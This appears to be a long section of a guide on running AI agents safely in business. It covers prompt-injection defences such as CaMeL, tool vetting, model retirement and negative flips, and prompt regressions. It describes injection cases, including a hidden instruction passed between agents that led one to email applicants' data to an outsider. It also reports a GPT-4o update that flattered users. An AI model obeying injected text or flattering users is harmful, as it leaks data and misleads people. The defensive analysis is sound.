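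A company can keep injected instructions from leaking data through an agent's sending tool only by revoking the tool before the agent first reads untrusted content, such as an email. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before losing the tool, it can send the secret out. Revoking the tool after the email but before the secret protects the secret, but the agent may already have sent other data from its memory.

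The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call and that the attacker cannot observe timing. It covers only leaks, not other harms such as deleting records or paying the wrong person. It also applies only to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. The accounts-payable agent chooses each step as it goes, so it would have to be rebuilt for the proof to apply.

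How much usefulness an agent loses when tools are removed depends on its task. An agent that only summarises emails can work without its web tool, but one that has to answer them can no longer do its job. As Dongol notes, a system that refuses every call also passes the security test, so a company has to measure separately whether the agent still completes its work. For the accounts-payable agent, the rule works only because the one tool left after reading, the draft payment, does little more than submit an invoice.

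### Six patterns for separating instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a principle much like the privilege-drop rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle, and they accept that none of these agents can do every task.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent gives up |
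|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request | Reacting to anything it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email | Adding a step when something unexpected turns up |
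| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document | Detail that doesn't fit the restricted answer |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Falsify a value that the second model extracts | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Falsify data inside the program | Cases the program didn't anticipate |
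| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal | Answers that draw on the removed text |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file could cause it to send other documents to an attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no, a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

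These patterns protect an agent's choice of action much better than they protect the data it uses. In the plan-then-execute pattern, if the plan is to email the boss, a calendar entry cannot make the agent email a stranger, but it can change the contents of the message. A company has to decide whether a false message to the right person would do serious harm.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is the best-known system that uses the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line. The planning model sees the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. For an invoice, it might write this program:

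```
text     = extract_text(attachment)
number   = quarantined_model("Find the order number", text)
order    = find_order(number)
receipt  = find_receipt(order)
supplier = find_supplier(order.supplier)
if receipt.quantity == order.quantity:
    prepare_payment(supplier.account, order.total)
```

The interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from the invoice, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has no tools. Hidden text in the PDF may deceive that model completely, but the program contains no step that edits the supplier register, and the quarantined model cannot add one. The worst it can do is return the wrong order number, which might lead to a draft payment for another open order.

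CaMeL also limits what false data can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before a tool runs, it checks these tags against the company's policies. One policy could require the account number to come from the supplier register, and another could stop bank details from going to anyone outside the finance team.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such tags mathematically. In its model, changing untrusted data cannot alter any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee holds only if the tags are correct. For example, if a fraudster has already persuaded an employee to change an account number in the register, CaMeL will treat the fraudster's account as a trusted value.

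### What CaMeL costs

The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If a supplier delivers 380 of 400 cartons and asks to be paid for the 380, the program above prepares no payment, because it has no step for a partial delivery. An ordinary agent could read the email and adjust the amount. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and many tools don't come with one.

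*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialised agents. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to lose less, so the drop may be smaller with the newest ones. The tests used no data policies, and a company that adds them may see more legitimate calls refused.

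On a separate set of 949 attacks per model, the average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

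For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had no successful attacks left to prevent on this test, yet it still reduced the number of tasks completed. The case for using it with a strong model therefore depends on attacks outside the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt may do better against GPT-5.5, and fixed tests have underestimated such attackers before. CaMeL seems worth the loss in completed tasks for an agent that can do something both serious and permanent. For an agent that drafts payments within tight limits, checks at the payment system provide much of the same protection and let the agent handle unusual invoices.

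The few attacks that got past CaMeL exposed a gap in the protection between agents. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent. Each agent followed its own rules, but the third trusted the whole request because it came from the coordinator, and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

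Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data to the next agent separately, and the planning model there sees only the instructions. No attack succeeded against it in the test, but it reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Another successor, *CaMeLoT*, adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so software can check a plan against such rules before running it.

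### Tools as a supply chain

The damage an agent could do can increase without anyone changing the agent. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads the supplier register through an MCP connector supplied by another company. At first, the connector only lets the agent look up suppliers, but an update adds a tool that edits supplier records. The harness fetches the new list of tools and adds the new tool's description to the prompt, and the model can now call that tool.

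OpenAI recommends treating every integration as a grant of power and keeping a registry of approved tools that lists each tool's owner, its purpose and the agents allowed to use it. A program called a gateway checks every tool call against the registry. If a lookup connector gains an editing action, the gateway blocks that action until the owner reviews it, but lookups still work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend approving specific versions of each tool, and warn about malicious tools with names similar to those of real ones. They recommend plain, standard tool descriptions because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

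The review has to cover combinations of tools. A connector that reads customer records may be acceptable on its own, and so may one that sends email, but an agent with both can send customer records to an outsider. The checklist by Breck and colleagues at Google includes a similar but weaker control, notification of dependency changes. A notification leaves the new action available until somebody reads the message, whereas the gateway blocks it.

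Two projects are trying to standardise where such checks happen, and both use the abbreviation ACS. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines the points at which an agent platform lets outside software inspect and control what the agent does. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, introduced the standard in a May 2026 press release, and it has since become part of OWASP's work. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification names eight such points, where a policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or send it to a person. It also specifies what happens when the check itself breaks down. These standards can let a company write a policy once and use it on several platforms, but the company must still decide which payments to refuse. They also work inside the agent's software, so the payment system still needs its own check.

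### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Binance reported the next day in its *Security Incident Update* that an attacker may have used an engineer's laptop to get into one of its services and submit unauthorised withdrawals. It had found no sign that anyone had stolen the private keys, the secret codes that control the wallets.

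Binance's fuller account, published in early November, traces the intrusion over several months. According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an engineer downloaded a malicious coding test during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved between developers' machines until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of the engineers who work on the wallets. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

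The account is preliminary. People planned and carried out the theft, using the company's AI along the way. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

An attacker who controls a laptop gains little from an AI tool that can reach only what the laptop can reach. But according to this limited account, the AI tools at Binance helped the attackers get closer to the wallets. A company should therefore assume that an attacker who takes over a machine or account also gains the access of any internal assistant that the machine or account can instruct.

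The attackers also didn't need the private keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a service that was authorized to approve them. This is the confused deputy problem again, in a conventional program. That service is the best place to limit the loss, by capping total withdrawals and requiring separate approval above the cap, because those limits apply whichever machine or tool sends the request.

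### Do strict limits push staff towards ungoverned tools?

An employee whose approved agent keeps refusing to work can often paste the same invoice into a personal account with another provider, leaving the company with no control over the data and no record of what happened. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people to do this. The warning is plausible, but OpenAI gives no figures. The results for CaMeL at least show that the temptation could be real, since staff would notice if an agent failed one more task in every eight.

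However, many of the most useful limits take away nothing that staff want. Dongol's email summariser works just as well without its web tool. The accounts-payable agent never needs to delete emails or contact unknown websites, so a clerk wouldn't notice if it lost the ability to do either. Companies can apply these limits straight away and debate convenience only for limits that affect real work, such as requiring approval for new bank details.

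When a control blocks a task, OpenAI suggests telling staff which control it was and what evidence would justify an exception. The company can then grant extra access that covers only that task and expires, instead of permanently widening the agent's permissions. If staff keep asking for the same exception, the company has probably set the limit in the wrong place, but it will learn this only if asking is easier than opening a personal account.

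## What happens to an application when its model is replaced?

A model swap is any replacement of the model behind an application, whether by the deployer or the provider. Few companies can keep the same model for long, and a swap can happen without anyone at the deployer noticing. After a swap, a payment system that refuses invoices without an open order will still refuse them, but the agent may work better or worse within such limits.

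### Four kinds of change

A pinned version is a fixed model version that a deployer requests by its exact name, such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. Pinning is the usual protection against unwanted model changes, but it prevents only some of them.

| Change | Who decides when | What pinning does |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer upgrades to a newer model | Deployer | Keeps the old model until the deployer is ready |
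| The provider retires a version, so the deployer has to move | Provider | Postpones the move until the retirement date |
| The provider puts another model behind the same name | Provider | Usually prevents it |
| The provider changes the software that runs the model | Provider | Nothing |

Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An application that requested this name got a new model both times, with no edits to its code.

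ChatGPT's users experienced the same kind of change in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name. People soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It also said that it had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI could reverse the update because it still had the old version, but companies whose staff relied on ChatGPT had to wait for it to do so.

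The software that runs a model can also change its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults from August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third disrupted the step that picks the next token from the model's probabilities. The models had not changed, so pinning a version did not protect customers. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users reported. A deployer can find such faults only by checking its agent's live work.

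### How long a pinned version lasts

Deployers reach most models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider. The table shows how much notice OpenAI promises before retiring a model, and how much Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations*. It compares these promises with a recent case from Google's Gemini API, recorded in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

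| Service | Minimum notice | Recent case | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| Gemini API | Varies by model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 | Go to another model |

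OpenAI can retire a model faster if safety or compliance concerns require it. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although neither is obviously a preview or a specialised variant. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* advised companies leaving GPT-5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, so a company that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide whether to test GPT-6.1 Sol too.

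Google's practice weakens pinning the most. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was forwarding requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, only eight weeks after releasing 3.7 for general use. An application that still uses the old name keeps running, but on a model its deployer may never have tested. If requests failed instead, the application would stop and somebody would investigate. Forwarding is probably better for an agent that sorts email, but an obvious failure seems safer for one that prepares payments.

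Forwarding can also change what a company pays. According to Releasebot, Google charges forwarded requests at the new model's rates. From 15 December, Google will forward requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models have the same price per token, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens on complex tasks, which would make it slower and more expensive.

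A model's retirement date depends on where the company buys access. Google sells its models through both the Gemini API and Google Cloud, under separate terms. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists that model as available until at least 19 May 2027, but the Gemini API began forwarding requests for it to 3.6 Flash in October 2026. Google Cloud ends access to a model after its retirement date. Anthropic warns that Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch, but may retire a model earlier for security or compliance reasons. A company's inventory therefore needs to name the service as well as the model.

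A replacement model that answers well may still be unusable if it doesn't run where the data must be processed. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer wrote that the model behind their family wellness application had to process data in Canada. The recommended replacements appeared to run only in the United States, the European Union or a global pool. Gemini 3.8 Flash became available in Canada on 9 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

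Requests that worked with the old model may also fail with the new one. For example, many applications set a parameter called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Anthropic's recent models return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default, and the latest version of its API has removed the parameter. Such errors are easy to find, but changes in the answers are harder to find, particularly when the new model is better on average.

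### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 past invoices. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 930, but the new one fails on 40 that the old one handled correctly.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
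| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises by three percentage points because the new model fixes 70 cases and breaks 40. The rise reflects only the difference between these two numbers, so it could equally come from 30 fixes and no breakages, or from 100 fixes and 70 breakages. A company that knows only the old and new models' accuracy cannot tell how many negative flips occurred.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) calculate the negative flip rate as a share of the cases the old model got right. Here that is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. Other researchers divide by all cases, which gives 4.0%. The two figures differ much more when the old model was often wrong.

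Negative flips can do more harm than an equal number of old errors, because people have adapted to the old ones. The clerks may know that the agent misreads one supplier's handwritten delivery notes and check those by hand, but they don't check the invoices it has always handled well. If all 40 flips involve contracts that count the payment period from delivery, the company will start paying those suppliers early. If the 70 fixes also only involve misspelled supplier names that the clerks were already catching, the more accurate model would leave the company worse off.

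### What the studies of version changes found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought wide attention to the problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

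Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test tried to run as part of the program. The prime test contained only prime numbers, so a model that could not work out the answer would still score very well if it nearly always answered "prime" and very badly if it nearly always answered "not prime". After Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions.

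The critics were right that the study did not show a loss of ability, but that is less reassuring for a deployer. An application that ran GPT-4's code directly stopped working in June, and its users would not have cared that the code inside the marks was sound. The study is best read as early evidence that behaviour changes between versions, and it provides little evidence about whether models get worse.

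Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab published a much larger comparison in October 2026, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones from 2019 and 2020. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The table shows four of these changes, all with a prompt that asks directly for a grade.

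| Change | Exact agreement with people, 2019 data | Exact agreement, 2020 data | Negative flips, share of all grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |

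The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, not of the older model's correct grades, as the paper describes it. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 56% to 60% of the passages. Losing 28% of those would lower agreement by at most 17 points, but it fell by more than 20. As a share of all grades, 28.0% means that GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the grades its predecessor got right. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 got wrong more than a quarter of the grades Llama 3 got right, even though it was much better on average.

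The last row covers one of the changes that Google made automatically on 8 October. With this prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash made mistakes on about one in 20 of the grades that 3.7 got right. That is the lowest rate of the four, but companies whose requests Google forwarded had no chance to decide whether it was acceptable.

The effect of a swap also depends on the prompt. Yu and colleagues tested a second prompt, in which the model rates a passage against a fixed list of questions and the grade is derived from those ratings. With that prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini raised agreement on the 2019 data from 39.0% to 45.1%. The same swap therefore made one application much worse and another better, and neither deployer could have predicted the effect from the provider's general benchmarks.

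People often disagree about how relevant a passage is, so a model that departs from the human grade isn't always wrong. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times, and its average agreement hardly varied, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes in averages. But they don't report how many individual grades changed between identical runs, so some of the negative flips may be ordinary variation.

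### Can a company predict which cases will flip?

If a company could tell which cases a new model was likely to get wrong after the old one had handled them correctly, it could send just those to a person or back to the old model. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign of such errors by comparing six pairs of old and new models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. One mathematics problem was to calculate the weekly income of a teacher who has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. The old model gave the correct answer, $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, the income from 13 classes, apparently because it counted the five weekday classes only once.

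Sheng and Lu tested signals of one model's uncertainty, such as the probability it gives its own answer, and signals of how much the two models differ on the same text. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a flipped case as riskier than one that stayed correct, so a random signal would score 50%.

No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 82% to 85% on the larger of two tests and 66% to 75% on the smaller, harder one. Signals that compare the two models helped more often on programming and difficult mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, flips occurred mostly among cases that were hard for the old model. But on one of the programming tests, the old model's confidence was close to useless, with scores between 44% and 64% for the five updates within a model family.

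The scores also depend on knowing beforehand which cases the old model got right, which nobody knows in live use. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions in the larger multiple-choice test, the score for the new model's confidence fell to between 59% and 63%.

In the three examples described, sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model caught between 29% and 40% of the flips when the better of two signals was used to pick the cases. Sending a case back also loses any improvement the new model made on it, and only one example showed a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on a test of at most 164 problems, or about three problems.

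All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training), far fewer than the leading models are thought to have, and none used extended reasoning. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal workings, which providers of closed models don't offer, so a deployer that buys access through an API can't use them even where they work. It has to run its own cases through both models instead.

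### A migration in practice

Tursio, a company that sells software for searching business databases in plain language, has described its own model changes in unusual detail in *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025). Its product launched on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4.5-preview with three months' notice, so Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

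Each customer question triggers an average of 33 model calls, which, among other things, turn the question into the parts of a database query. With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. In some failures, the model misinterpreted the data. For example, both newer models could treat a column called TIMES_LATE as being about dates. Other failures involved formatting, such as when GPT-4.5-preview added messages that Tursio's software could not read.

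OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated ones. The old prompt for extracting search filters was a few short sentences with some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format, what to return when there are no filters, and how closely a value must match the customer's words. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

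This result is less impressive than it sounds. Tursio had built its tests around GPT-4-32k, so a perfect score for that model was a condition of the experiment, and it rewrote the prompts in response to the failures. Passing the same tests afterwards shows that the known faults are gone. Tripathi and colleagues recognise the problem, because they also built a separate set of 110 questions, drawn from hundreds of real workloads and sorted into three levels of difficulty. They now follow these steps:

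1. Run the 110 questions on the new model and find the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind the failures, using the provider's guide to the new model.
3. Repeat until every question passes.
4. Run the older tests as well. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the method has reduced this to a couple of weeks. A migration of a couple of months could use up a 60-day notice period, so a company that starts building its tests when the retirement notice arrives may not have time to use them.

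The company should keep those tests and its prompts in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who used them had to move their test cases as well as their models.

### Running two versions, then switching gradually

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, response times and costs before switching. This is simple for a chatbot, but with an agent the company must keep the second copy from acting. Otherwise, both copies of an agent that handles payments would draft one for each invoice.

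One solution is to let the new version process the same invoice while the harness intercepts its tool calls. When the new version requests purchase order 7731, the harness returns the result that the old version received. This works as long as both versions make the same calls. If the new version searches by supplier name instead, no stored result exists, and the company needs a test copy of its finance systems to see what would happen next. The first call that differs is often worth examining anyway, because it shows which decision has changed.

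After this comparison, the company can give the new version a small share of real work, perhaps 5% of invoices, and increase the share if the results stay good. Each invoice should stay with one version from start to finish, since every step builds on the previous ones. The first 5% should include some unusual invoices, because the company will learn little about partial deliveries if it begins with its simplest supplier.

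A rollback returns all the work to the old version of the model. The company also has to restore the old prompt, the tool descriptions and the code that reads the model's output, because prompts written for GPT-4.1 may not suit its predecessor. A rollback doesn't recall payments the new version has already prepared or delete false notes it saved in the agent's memory, so somebody has to find and correct those.

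A company also cannot roll back once the provider has retired the old version. Suppose it has 60 days' notice, spends two weeks on testing and takes four weeks to move all its invoices to the new version. It then has 18 days left to roll back. Suppliers could easily take longer than that to complain about late or missing payments, so companies should aim to finish migrating well before the retirement date.

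### When the model disappears without notice

A notice period is reliable only if the provider controls the withdrawal date. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. Pinning a version does not help in such a case, because the pinned model is unavailable.

A fallback model is one the company can switch to when its main model is unavailable. In June, an older Anthropic model would have been enough, because the order covered only two models. A failure or order that affects a provider's entire service requires a fallback from another provider, which takes much more work. The second provider's model needs its own version of the prompts, and the harness has to translate the tool descriptions and results into a different format. The company also needs a contract, credentials,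 enough capacity for its full load, and permission to process the same data in the same places.

The company then has to test the fallback as thoroughly as it would test an upgrade. Even an older model from the same family can fail cases that the current model handles correctly. In the study by Yu and colleagues, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 turned 21.8% of all grades from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade. Models also vary widely in their resistance to prompt injection, so a switch made to keep processing invoices could make the agent easier to deceive. The payment system should apply the same limits to both models.

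A fallback model that nobody uses will stop working over time, as the company adds tools and edits the main prompt. Sending it a little real work every week would reveal this, and would also show whether its provider has retired or replaced it. For some agents, the cheaper fallback is to pause the agent and have people do its work. If clerks can process urgent invoices by hand for three weeks, a company may not need a second model, provided that someone has checked that the clerks still have the access and knowledge to do it.

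### When the owner decided to retrain

Under the earlier checklists, the organisation that owned a model usually decided when to change it. The US bank regulators asked for a review at least once a year and a new validation after any material change. Breck and colleagues at Google wanted an alert when a model became too old, because its owner might leave it in service while the world changed. A deployer that rents a model has the opposite problem, because the provider may replace it before the deployer has finished learning how it behaves. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available in the Gemini API from 13 August to 8 October 2026, so an annual review could have missed it.

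The idea of negative flips predates agents, and Sheng and Lu trace it to 2021 research on image and text classifiers. The owner of the 2018 invoice classifier could have trained a new version to preserve the old one's correct answers, or decided not to release it. A deployer that buys access through an API can refuse an upgrade only until the old model's retirement date, and usually cannot train the replacement to agree with it.

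A company can recover this control by running an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for others to download. The company can then keep the same version for as long as it likes and choose when to update the software that runs it. But it has to operate the servers itself and give up the strongest closed models. This could be worthwhile for an agent with a narrow, stable task, such as matching invoices to orders.

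For everyone else, the most useful of the old maintenance items is the bank regulators' request for a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. The regulators had in mind the occasional supplier that stops supporting a product, but a company with agents should expect to use its plan about once a year for each model. It should also put the provider's retirement dates in the same calendar as its own financial deadlines, so that it doesn't have to change the accounts-payable model in the week it closes the books.

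## How do prompt changes break working applications, and how are changes tested?

When a deployer edits the prompt, an application can change even though its model stays the same. Anyone who can write a sentence can make such an edit, and it takes effect on the next request. Prompts do much of what code does in conventional software. But a compiler or similar tool rejects some coding mistakes before the program starts, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. No tool rejects a badly worded instruction, because a model accepts any text and produces an answer.

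Programmers divide code into parts, so changing how a program prints dates rarely affects how it looks up bank accounts. A prompt has no such divisions because the model generates each token from all the text before it, so changing one sentence of it can affect any part of the output.

Suppose the clerks find the accounts-payable agent's notes too long, and a manager adds "Be brief and avoid unnecessary steps" to the system prompt. The notes get shorter, but the agent might also drop the order number that another program reads from each note, or skip the warehouse lookup when the price already matches. It might even prepare a payment it would previously have declined to prepare. Any of these failures would be a prompt regression.

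### An experiment with generic improvements

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five prompt versions on two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three tasks with 30 cases each. In the extraction task, the model had to return data in JSON, a format other software can read, with no text around it. In the document task, it had to answer from supplied passages and cite them. The third task tested whether it followed instructions such as writing a set number of bullet points. A case passed only if the output met every automatic check.

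The table shows how many cases Qwen passed with four of the prompts. The fifth, which added a short reminder to follow instructions, made little difference.

| Task | Baseline | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Total of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 | 69 |

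The generic rules cut Qwen's document score from 26 to 9 but left the total almost unchanged. The full system prompt raised the total from 50 to 65, but the model passed 10 fewer of the 30 document cases. A company that looked only at the total would have adopted this prompt and made its document assistant worse. The effect also depended on the model, as the same generic rules raised Llama's document score from 19 to 22.

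The large gains in extraction came partly from a weak baseline prompt, which often produced JSON wrapped in formatting marks or explanations. The document checks looked only for citation marks and expected words, so an answer could pass without being true. Commey ran each case once and generated many of them from templates. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 26 to 9, but it could easily explain Llama's changes of three cases. Both models are also far smaller than the ones most companies would choose for an agent. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking edit can seriously harm performance on one task, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with a leading model.

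### Faulty prompts in live products

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that made it give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI already reviewed prompt changes, but it said that whoever made this one had circumvented the review, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder reports that xAI restored the old prompt. The company also promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them alone, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

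Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a 7 July update to code elsewhere in the system brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI found the three lines responsible through ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt one at a time and rerunning it. One line told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. That instruction is harmless when the post is friendly, but xAI said that in threads containing hate speech it led Grok to reinforce the hate. This is xAI's own account, but it is plausible given how prompts work.

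A less dramatic case from 2026 is more useful to most companies because the developer had tested the edit. While preparing its coding agent, Claude Code, for the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added a system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and the line went live on 16 April. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

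Two other changes made the fault harder to find. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a separate bug had made the agent lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in quality. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of each line.

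Anthropic's users helped to find the fault because they were watching the agent work. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user's comment on a related complaint, which said that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. An accounts-payable agent is such a pipeline, so a supplier might be the first to notice a wrong due date.

### Keeping track of prompt versions

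Programmers keep code in a version-control system, which records who changed which line and when, and can restore any earlier version. A company should keep its prompts there too, and require a second person to review each edit. The May case shows that companies need to enforce this requirement. If the live system loads only reviewed prompts, an employee can't skip the review by editing the live copy.

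A version has to include everything that affects the output: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the model version and its settings, and the harness code. If an employee changes the prompt and the model on the same day and quality falls, the company won't know which change to reverse.

The July case exposed a different gap. The harness builds the prompt from pieces, so the text that reaches the model can change even when nobody has edited the prompt file. One safeguard is for the harness to compute a fingerprint of each prompt's fixed parts, a short code that changes if any character in them changes. If the fingerprint doesn't match that of an approved version, the harness stops. This check would stop an agent whose instructions had been discarded before it answered anyone.

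### From held-out data to an evaluation suite

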